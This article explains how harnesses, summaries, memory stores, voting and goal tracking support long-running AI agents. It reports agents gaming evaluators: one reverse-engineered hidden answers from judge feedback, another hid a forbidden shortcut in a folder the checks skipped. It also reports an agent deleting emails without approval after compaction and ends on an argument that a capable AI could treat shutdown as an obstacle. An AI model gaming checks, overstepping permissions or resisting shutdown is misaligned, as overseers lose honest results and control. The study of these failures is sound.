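Since y − 1 is also a factor of f, the code treated it as repeated and removed it. The derivative with respect to y is x − 1, which shares no factor with y − 1, so checking both variables would have removed nothing. SymPy already had a function that could differentiate with respect to any variable. The agent had read it but had not yet changed any files.

At this point the twelve models each compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and a fresh run of the agent continued from each summary. Each run had eight more actions, as many as the original run had needed. All twelve summaries explained the bug correctly, but only eight named the function. With one of those eight, the agent wrote the repair in its second action. The four runs without the name all failed. They had to find the function again, which took about four of their eight actions. One of them ended with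 a single changed line, which imported the function but never used it. Four of the eight runs that had the name also failed.

Outside a test, the agent would probably have had more than eight actions, and the missing name would have delayed it by a few minutes. An omission does more damage when the agent in the next session has no reason to suspect one. Suppose Friday's handoff for the billing job lists every finished batch but doesn't mention the negative discounts. On Saturday, an agent might mistake the rejected invoice lines for corrupt data and delete them, and the company would charge those customers full price.

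A note can also mislead even when it contains the right fact. In a third case, the agent had found an article with eight authors when the question required seven. All twelve summaries included the mismatch. Three described the article as ruled out and one only listed the discrepancy, and the agent succeeded from all four. The other eight left open whether the article might still be the right one, and five of the runs that started from them used all 39 remaining actions without finding the answer. Sounding decisive does not always help, however, because summaries that presented a guess as settled were common among the runs that gave up too early.

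### What the files preserve by themselves

Across 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts, it succeeded 56.7% of the time after compaction. With summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best summarizer, it succeeded 68.5% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the loss in ordinary use, because the summaries were very short and the agent had no spare actions to repeat work.

The coding tasks allow a more useful comparison, because Chen and colleagues also ran the agent without any summary. The table gives the agent's success rate when the interruption came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

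| What the continuing agent received | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Partly finished files, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Partly finished files and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

Late in a task, the partly finished files alone raised success from 15.6% to 71.9%, and the summary added another 14 points. Early in a task, the summary didn't help. Much of a coding agent's memory is therefore the code itself, which the harness keeps without anyone choosing what to save. In web research, by contrast, the evidence existed only in the context window, and success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% as the interruption came later. The billing job falls between the two, since the database shows which customers have moved but not why the agent changed its plan.

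### Rules that disappear

Summaries are particularly bad at preserving instructions about how to do the work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were told to rebuild a program but not to copy it, use the internet, or derive their version from the original. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the harness explicitly prompted models to include constraints. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitting 2.7 rules on average and Claude Opus 4.6's omitting 0.5. The lost rules did not explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

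The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Compaction lost 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement from the half-built product, but not an instruction to leave a folder alone.

When compaction drops an instruction, the agent can go on to violate it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without permission. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model, so the rate may not carry over to stronger models.

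But this problem has a good solution outside the model. In their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. When a separate extractor collected the constraints and attached them to the summary, more than 90% survived. A harness can also carry the original instructions forward word for word, which requires no judgment. Both methods work because a programmer knows in advance that prohibitions will matter, but nobody could have written a similar rule for the negative discounts.

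### Keeping everything

If the difficulty is knowing what to keep, a harness can keep everything. Anthropic does this in Managed Agents, its service for running long jobs. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness adds every event to a session log stored outside both the context window and the harness. The log is append-only, so new events go at the end and never overwrite old ones. The harness can still compact the context window, but the original text stays in the log. The model can use the getEvents() command to request any stretch of the log, such as the few events before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new one can load the log and continue.

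The log makes it possible to recover from a bad guess. In the SymPy case, the agent could have looked up the function it had read earlier. But it would first have had to suspect that it had read something useful, and any part of the log it retrieves takes up space in the context window again.

Salle and colleagues tested a similar idea with the harness held fixed. Before each compaction, the harness saved the whole history to a file, and the summary gave the file's location. This did no better than ordinary summaries on any of three benchmarks. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The PaperBench test covered only three papers with two runs each, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The stronger models may also have had little to recover. GPT-5.4 scored no worse even after 16 or more compactions, probably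 because its work was already on disk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about jobs where the agent's work doesn't leave the important facts on disk.

A harness can store pieces of the history in a database so that the agent doesn't have to search a long log. A search then returns the pieces that best match the current question. This works well for a single fact, such as a customer's old account number, but less well for a chain of decisions, because the search may return one decision without the others. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) describes this problem and a related one, in which records of mistaken attempts are stored alongside valid ones. A search for a failed invoice import, for example, might return a plan without any sign that the agent had abandoned it. According to *Agent Memory* (2026), condensing a history into separate facts makes later prompts much shorter,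 but building the store can require orders of magnitude more model processing.

Experiments that hold the memory store fixed show how much judgment about using it matters. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) compares three ways of using the same store in the same harness. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 59.7% of the time when it always received a fixed number of the closest matches, 63.4% when a language model controlled the searches, and 67.9% with a controller that had learned how to use the store. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the scores in the same order were 21.2%, 20.6% and 22.4%. The paper doesn't define its error margins, so the GAIA differences may be noise.

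Showing the agent well-chosen notes works better than showing it everything in the store. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model maintains a bank of notes and decides when to remind the working agent of them. Giving the agent the whole bank at every step helped, but scores were 2.8 points lower on average than with selective reminders. Models can also organize some of their memory themselves. On 51 hard problems in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), every model that arranged its own notes did better than the standard retrieval systems.

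A second model, called separately, can therefore make this judgment instead of the model doing the work. Developers can also train the working model to make it. *AutoCompact* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train a model on when to summarize and what to include. But a second model that sends reminders has to follow the job closely enough to recognize what matters. In the billing migration, it would need both Friday's discovery about discounts and Saturday's rejected invoice lines, and would have to infer that one explains the other.

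## Retries, voting and error correction

An agent with a complete record of its work can still get a step wrong, and a long job gives it many chances to do so. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, and nothing repairs a mistake, a run of s steps succeeds with probability

pˢ

If an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right (p = 0.999), half of all runs will have failed by about step 693. If the billing migration took 300 steps, that agent would complete it about three times in four, while an agent with a 99% chance per step would complete it about one time in twenty.

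Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the success rate has fallen to a chosen level a:

H = ln a / ln p

For a success rate of one half, H rises from 69 steps to 693 when per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but the agent could do jobs ten times as long.

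The formula describes a worst case, because agents do repair some of their mistakes. *MASIF* (2026) catalogued local errors in multi-agent systems and found that the agent that made the error corrected it within a turn in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. The value of s is also hard to determine for a real job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Failures also add steps, and can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty.

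### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length as METR does, by the time a skilled person needs, rather than by counting steps. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

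This fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were already four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, rather than the three times that a constant risk of failure predicts. People also completed more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks, when a constant risk based on their success rate at an hour and a half predicts about 6%. They may have been better than agents at correcting their mistakes, although averaging over people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

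In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the hypothesis that the risk of failure is constant, after a new analysis allowed the risk to change during a task. In that analysis, the parameter k is 1 if the risk is constant, less than 1 if it falls and more than 1 if it rises. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

If an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, decomposition would make failure more likely, because each fresh agent that takes over part of a job starts when the risk is highest. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues on these grounds that splitting a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry.

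But the evidence for a falling risk comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a comparison cannot show how the risk changes within a task. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 90% and each hour of a hard task with probability 10%, and that half the tasks of every length are easy. It will complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, more than the 25% we would expect if every task had the same constant risk. The risk is still constant within each task, but almost all the two-hour tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

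Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, since both require getting through two hours. If the risk rises during a task, the two one-hour runs should do better because they avoid the riskier second hour. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no model whose 95% interval indicated a falling risk. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, runs from different batches indicated a rising risk.

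The second result is less secure. On the January suite, it held for three of the five strong models that allowed the same comparison. It held for none of ten when Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The result also depends on the first hour of a two-hour task being like a one-hour task. The data would look the same if tasks got harder for AI faster than they got longer for people. So there is little support for the claim that fresh agents start at a disadvantage, but no one has shown that agents get steadily worse as they go either. Settling this would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

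### Learning from its own mistakes, badly

Sinha and colleagues tested a much simpler task in which they could follow every step. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It needed no plan or outside knowledge, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

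Accuracy on each turn also fell as the run continued, so p was not constant. Models might cope badly with long inputs, or seeing their own mistakes might make them more likely to make new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history that the models saw. Very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, but the more errors the history contained, the worse they did. This is probably because training on text teaches a model to continue whatever pattern it sees, including a pattern of wrong sums.

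The effect persisted in larger models but disappeared in "thinking" models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Qwen3's thinking versions were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Thinking also let models complete much longer tasks in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4. Since most agents now run on models that reason in this way, their own past errors probably do less damage than they did in 2025. The effect may persist in messier work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures by hand and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of those on GAIA and 48% of those on ALFWorld, though deciding whether a step was wrong is fairly subjective in such work.

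For models without thinking, the harness could fix much of the problem by showing them only the most recent turns, because the current total contains everything the next turn needs from the past. Asking the models to check their earlier sums worked less well, because the checking used up the context window and produced arithmetic errors of its own. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly with the small model tested.

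### A million moves without a mistake

MAKER, the puzzle-solving system mentioned earlier, uses both a clean context and voting at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require at least 1,048,575.

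Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) recounts that reasoning models failed completely when they tried to write out whole solutions to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than about eight disks, which some people saw as a failure of reasoning. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) later gave models an explicit rule for every move of a ten-disk puzzle and found that their accuracy fell as one would expect if small random errors were accumulating. If that is the cause, the remedy is to catch each error before the next move builds on it.

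MAKER gives each move to a separate model call. The call receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The harness sends the same request several times and counts identical answers as votes, until one answer has k more votes than any other. It then passes the winning position to the next call. The harness throws away any response that is too long or in the wrong format rather than trying to repair it, because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

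The effect of the voting is easy to calculate if all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. A correct answer with probability p then races against one wrong answer with probability 1 − p. This is the old problem of gambler's ruin, in which two players bet until one is a set amount ahead. The correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each call does m steps, the harness has to hold s/m of these votes. Meyerson and colleagues again allow only one rival answer, which goes wrong at a single step, so the odds within each vote stay the same. The probability of completing the whole task without an error is then

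p_full = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s/m)

With one move per call and p = 0.999, the formula gives the following for 20 disks.

| Required lead | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 are right |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| k = 2 | about 1 in a million | about 35% |
| k = 3 | about 1 in a billion | about 99.9% |

Each extra vote of lead makes an error roughly a thousand times rarer, so the required lead, k, needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. A task of a billion steps would need a lead of four votes for a 95% chance of success. The total cost of one-step calls therefore grows as s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

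With longer calls, the approximate cost is

c · s · k / (pᵐ⁻¹ · (2p − 1))

where c is the cost of generating one step. It grows exponentially with m, because long answers are less and less likely to be free of errors, and the harness has to keep sampling until enough of them agree. At p = 0.999 this takes a while to matter. A hundred steps per call would cost only about 10% more than one step per call, and would save repeating the instructions before every move, whereas 10,000 steps per call would cost about 22,000 times as much. So the formula by itself doesn't require steps as small as MAKER's. The stronger reason for them is that p may fall as a call gets longer, as it did in the running sums.

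### The run itself

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models got single moves wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest error rate, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, was the cheapest commercial model with the cost of voting included. The researchers aimed for a 95% chance of success, which required k = 3, and limited responses to 750 tokens. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

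MAKER settled nearly every move within a few votes, but move 10,241 took 18. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on this move the model often read one list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk, and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. In these wrong answers, the model also wrote the resulting position in two different ways. MAKER counts answers as the same only if they match exactly, so this split the votes for the mistake.

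Voting depends on errors being nearly independent. In an earlier trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. But with so few errors, the trial could have detected only a strong correlation. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, especially when the researchers counted overlong responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those responses barely changed the average error rate but removed many of the double errors. The model was most likely to repeat a mistake when it was confused, which often showed in the length or format of its answer.

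### The plan in every prompt

MAKER's strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. This requires only the last move and the current position, so no model call had to decide what to remember from earlier in the run. The designers had also decided in advance what counted as a step and how many there would be, so no call had to judge whether the puzzle was finished.

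Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (ideas, plans and strategies) from execution (carrying them out), and they set out to test only execution. Cognizant likewise describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The run shows that a harness can make a very unreliable process reliable over a million dependent steps, which is the best evidence for full absorption so far. But people supplied the plan, so it is evidence about jobs for which somebody already has one.

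Such jobs exist outside puzzles. In the billing migration, matching the fields of one customer's old record to the new format needs only that record and a page of instructions, and two answers are easy to compare. Reading the total from a scanned invoice or assigning a complaint to one of ten categories would also qualify. But some of these jobs don't need voting, because if the instructions are precise enough, a programmer can turn them into ordinary code. A short program solves the Tower of Hanoi too. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they were testing how far models can scale, and didn't need the solution. In practice, the method suits steps that are too varied for code but still have one clearly right answer. It helps little with writing a paragraph of a report, where no two good answers match, or with deciding what to do about the negative discounts, where nobody has written down the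 steps.

Even when a job consists of applying rules, dividing it too finely may introduce new errors. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divided the job of working out sales tax in several ways and recorded where each failed run first went wrong. With one worker for the whole job, there were 49 failures, 30 of which began with the choice of jurisdiction. The finest division nearly eliminated that error but still had 46 failures, 39 of which began at the last step, where one worker had to reconcile the results. Two intermediate divisions did best, with 34 failures each. This was a small pilot, but the pattern is plausible because finer division leaves more work for whoever combines the results.

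A model can also do the dividing itself. In a smaller trial, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini multiply large numbers. In some calls the model proposed ways to split each multiplication into two simpler problems, and in others it voted on the proposals. It then solved the small problems in further calls and voted again on how to combine the answers. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six digits. This moves part of the planning into short calls, which full absorption requires. But multiplication has well-known methods that must have appeared many times in the model's training data, so the trial gives little evidence about whether a model can divide jobs that nobody has divided before.

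### When voting makes things worse

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on a less regular puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of colored pieces on a one-dimensional board must swap places by sliding and jumping. With n pieces in each block, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 168 when n = 12. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the winning strategy and each call made one move. With voting that continued until one answer led by three, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11 but only 16% at n = 12, although the same method had completed a million moves of the puzzle in MAKER.

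The cause was a few hard moves. In Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to twelve disks, o4-mini had an error rate of no more than 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping it was almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has the rest, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the correct answer's chance of winning to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to less than 2%. The average error rate, which one would normally measure before a long run, does not reveal this problem.

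Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model generate moves further ahead. The harness first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they don't, it samples the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote among these longer answers on the disputed move. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can correct within the same answer. Starting one move earlier also means that the hard move isn't always the first in the answer. This method raised o4-mini's success rate to 100% at n = 11 and 56% at n = 12.

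The harness looks ahead only when the first answers disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they all make. The hard moves largely differed between models, and voting still worked well for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 at some sizes, so mixing models in the vote should catch some of the errors they don't share.

These results count against the idea that smaller steps are always safer, though they don't refute full absorption, since eight moves is still a short call. A model limited to one move per call can't find out within that call that the move leads nowhere. Without voting, GPT-5.2 did better at the larger sizes when it could make any number of moves per call than when it had to make one at a time. Once its first move was right, its later moves tended to be right too, whereas models without thinking had trouble with their own earlier errors.

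### Actions that change something

A harness can collect any number of votes before it moves a disk in a puzzle, and it can likewise hold back a command to a live database until enough model calls agree on it. Few of an agent's actions change anything outside the agent, so a harness could reserve voting for those that do. A programmer can usually identify these actions by the tool involved, since a tool that sends email changes something outside the agent and one that only reads files does not.

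Retrying takes less computation than voting when a reliable check exists. If an attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the check always recognizes success, three attempts will include a success about 94% of the time. Retrying can work even when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, which is why proof checkers are so useful in mathematics. But the harness must be able to detect a failed attempt and undo it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that issued an invalid command, got no error message, and carried on with further commands that depended on it. In another case, the agent overlooked a message saying that permission had been denied. A harness can catch the denied permission by reading the error code, but to catch the invalid command it needs a separate test of whether the command did what it should have.

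By the time a check fails, the original mistake may be many steps back. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied failed runs of 20 to 200 steps in software, computer use and science, and concluded that the first mistake determines the outcome. Retrying only the step that failed the check then fixes a symptom and leaves the original mistake in place. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, fixed at least one error in 47% of the financial modelling tasks in which it met any, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 50%. But M2.5 went on to finish only 9% of those tasks correctly, while Opus 4.6 finished 45%. After M2.5 fixed an error, the rest of its work was usually still too flawed to save.

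Voting cannot repair that kind of damage either, because every vote starts from the same damaged work. If Friday's handoff note in the billing job leaves out the negative discounts, ten fresh calls will all read that note and might vote unanimously to delete the rejected invoice lines.

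## Keeping track of the goal and deciding when the work is done

The ten calls that vote to delete the rejected invoice lines would all follow their note correctly. But the company wants every customer to owe the same amount on Tuesday as on Friday, and the deletions would prevent that. If the harness stored this requirement separately from the notes and compared the totals before letting the work continue, it would detect the mismatch, but the comparison wouldn't show how to resolve it.

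Agents sometimes declare a task done too early, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with a half-built website. They can also drift from the goal, often by working on an obstacle long after it has stopped mattering. They tend to praise their own output too, so one of Anthropic's harnesses has a separate agent judge it.

### Lists, hooks and loops

The simplest external record of a goal is a list of requirements, each marked as passing or failing, like the 200 features that Young's team listed for its copy of claude.ai. A model that starts a session and finds 150 features still marked as failing is unlikely to conclude that the site is finished. But the model that builds a feature also updates that feature's mark, so the list is only as accurate as the model's testing.

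A list also doesn't help an agent that stops consulting it. To prevent drift from the goal, a harness can keep it in the model's input throughout the run. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI /goal Workflows* (2026), OpenAI added a goal feature to its coding agent, Codex, on 30 April 2026. The user's text serves as both the opening prompt and the test of completion, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends the feature for work in which each step depends on what Codex has just learned, such as reproducing a test that fails only sometimes. The software stores the goal and keeps the run going, but the model judges whether the work is done and chooses the next action.

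A harness can also use a small program called a stop hook to intercept an agent's attempt to end its run and send it back to work. Claude Code's goal feature gives a separate model the decision to stop. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this small, fast model checks after every turn whether the user's condition holds, and Claude starts another turn if it doesn't. The run ends when the condition holds, when the checking model judges it impossible, or when an error comes up that the user has to fix.

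The cruder "Ralph" loop, which the software engineer Huntley describes in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, is a one-line program that starts a coding agent with a fixed prompt file and restarts it whenever it exits. Each round begins with an empty context window, so only the files and their version history carry over. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, uses a stop hook to supply the same prompt again. Anthropic considers it best for projects with clear criteria for success.

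In its one-line form, the loop keeps running even after the agent has finished the work. The Pragmatic Engineer lists reasons for doubt about such loops, including agents that drift and the cost to companies that pay by the token. Nous Research, which develops an agent called Hermes, says its own goal feature most often fails by stopping too early or continuing endlessly, and blames vague goals for both. Its remedy is a written contract stating what must not change, which files and tools the agent may use, and when the agent should stop and ask. A judge model then accepts the work only on concrete evidence, such as test output.

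For the billing job, "move all the customers" would be too vague a goal. A program can check a goal like "Every balance matches Friday's backup to the cent, and nobody has received an invoice twice." Writing that goal requires understanding the job well, and the person who writes it has largely decided when the agent should stop before the work begins.

### Reminding an agent that cannot leave

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) directly compares some of these methods. The benchmark has 134 tasks that took human experts 57 hours on average, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. In a side experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 worked on 14 of them, including rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language and locating the source of groundwater pollution from measurements in wells.

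Each model was scheduled for three runs per task in each of three harnesses, with 12 hours per run. The base harness kept one session going, with a stop hook to prevent it from quitting and an automatic restart after crashes. In goal mode, the agent wrote down a goal at the start, kept it active, and marked it complete only after validating the work. The Ralph loop started up to 100 fresh sessions of at most two hours each on the same files. Each session read and updated a progress file, and the harness added the judge's feedback to that file. The average scores, out of 100, were as follows.

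| Model | Base harness | Goal mode | Ralph loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |

For GPT-5.5, the averages are nearly equal, but scores on individual tasks varied widely. The Ralph loop raised the model's score on the pollution task from 38.5 to 62.2 and lowered its score on a software design task from 62.5 to 41.7. GPT-5.4 seems to have gained from goal mode, but two tasks account for more than four fifths of the gain, which would be about one point without them. One of those tasks had only two valid runs out of three. On the other, GPT-5.4 scored 20.8 with the base harness, 54.2 in goal mode and zero in the Ralph loop, which suggests that chance strongly affects scores from so few runs.

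Since all the runs started from a harness built to keep the agent working, the experiment can't show how much a stop hook helps. It does suggest that reminding a strong model of its goal adds little once something prevents it from stopping early. Restarting the model also seems to do little harm, as long as the files survive. Restarting did lower scores when ByteDance's researchers discarded everything between attempts. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 when they took the best of six separate two-hour attempts.

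### Checking work before recording it

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moves more of the goal tracking out of the agent that carries out the task. The harness runs in rounds with three roles, and the same model normally plays all three.

A manager keeps the record, which lists requirements, files and discovered facts and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager receives the original task, the record so far and the reports of earlier checks, but has no access to the computer. It uses the record to write a contract for a single subtask, stating the subtask's aim, limits and acceptance criteria.

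An executor then has up to 30 minutes to carry out the contract in a fresh context. It can plan, use tools and revise its work. At the end it writes a short report, and the harness discards the rest of its history.

Next, an auditor inspects the files and screens directly. It reads the executor's report, which may help it find things, but never sees the reasoning behind it. The auditor may only look, and if it changes anything relevant to the task, the manager can't use the audit to mark a requirement as completed. The executor's claim to have finished doesn't change the record. After reading the audit, the manager writes another contract, declares the task done or blocked, or asks the user for information or permission. A run can last up to 25 rounds.

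Ma and colleagues tested this on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with typed commands. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8% of them in Claude Code, and 80.7% when Claude Code served as the executor inside the new harness. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same change raised its success rate from 69.7% to 77.2%. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 desktop tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, the number of tasks Qwen completed rose from three to nine (2.8% to 8.3%). On 34 of those tasks, the number Claude Opus 4.7 completed rose from seven to twelve (20.6% to 35.3%).

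The OSWorld figures call for some caution because the comparison runs took one screen action at a time, while the new harness could also use the command line. The WeaveBench comparison is fairer, but Qwen used 2.3 times as many tokens in the new harness, so some of the improvement may come from additional attempts. More computation can't explain all the gains, though. The harness used 24% fewer tokens than Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, and on 17 of the WeaveBench tasks Opus 4.7's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.81 with about a third fewer tokens. More importantly, these comparisons introduced the record, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so we can't tell which of the three mattered most.

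Individual runs give some idea of how the harness helped. In one task, a dialog box in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, stopped responding. The agent in plain Claude Code noticed but kept returning to the dialog for more than 400 steps. In the new harness, the record listed the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, and later executors went straight to looking for that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

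In another task, the agent had to use the word processor LibreOffice to fix the heading styles in a document. In Claude Code it edited the underlying file instead, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. In the new harness the executor used LibreOffice as instructed, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the file, and the score was 0.89. Each example is a single pair of runs chosen as an illustration, but the failures are the kind that the designers meant to prevent.

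An auditor that runs on the same model as the executor will probably share some of its blind spots. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that auditing can't supply an ability the model lacks. Gains were smaller on several short analytical tasks, and some results got worse.

Another weakness of evaluators is that an agent can start working for their approval instead of the goal. ByteDance's researchers found several examples while building *EdgeBench*. One task was to simulate fluid flowing past a cylinder, and the judge reported the size of the error in each case. Over more than 400 submissions, an agent used these errors to calculate the hidden answers, then submitted a table of them and scored a perfect 1.0. The best solution based on physics scored 0.165. In another task, an agent discovered that the checks against cheating skipped one folder, so it moved a forbidden shortcut there.

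These cases came from development and deliberate stress tests, so they don't show how often agents cheat. The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks, limited submissions and made the feedback less detailed. Less detailed feedback also gives an honest agent less to work with, a trade-off that anyone designing an evaluator faces.

### Why a list may not be enough

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave a reason to doubt that storing a goal outside the model achieves much. His *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) responded to people who found it reassuring that language models didn't seem to want anything.

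Soares argues that because long tasks take place in a large world full of surprises, a system will finish them reliably only if it finds a way around each obstacle and turns back towards the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which describes what a system does and implies nothing about feelings. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. On this view, being able to do long tasks is nearly the same thing as tending to want things, and having the ability without the tendency would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

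Soares adds, with less argument, that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they came to want good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. An AI that is very good at getting around obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Even a very good plan can't do the steering in advance, as Soares explained in an earlier comment that a participant quoted in the discussion of the post. A plan for a series of experiments would have to include what to do after every possible result of the first one, then after every result of each possible second one, and so on until it was far too large to write down. For the same reason, nobody can print a winning list of chess moves before the game, and a chess program has to run again on each new position. A requirement such as "every balance matches"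 avoids this problem because it specifies only the end result, but something then has to work out how to get there after each surprise.

One participant replied that the user could ask again at each step which action would best serve the goal. Paul Christiano argued that a system could answer such questions well without wanting the goal in the sense that matters for AI risk. One can test this by asking the system about the opposite goal. If its advice is equally good, the user can control what it pursues by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to do that. Another participant compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term and keeps redirecting the work. Corporations seem to reach distant goals in this way without every part of them wanting those goals.

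A defender of Soares answered that such a system would be very safe but would still count as wanting things, because the post had made no claim about where the wanting was or who controlled it. Much of the dispute is then about what "wanting" means. Christiano's test is still useful, because it distinguishes a goal that someone can replace by editing text from one that training has fixed in the model. The participant who proposed the comparison with an employee accepted that the reassurance would weaken if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning.

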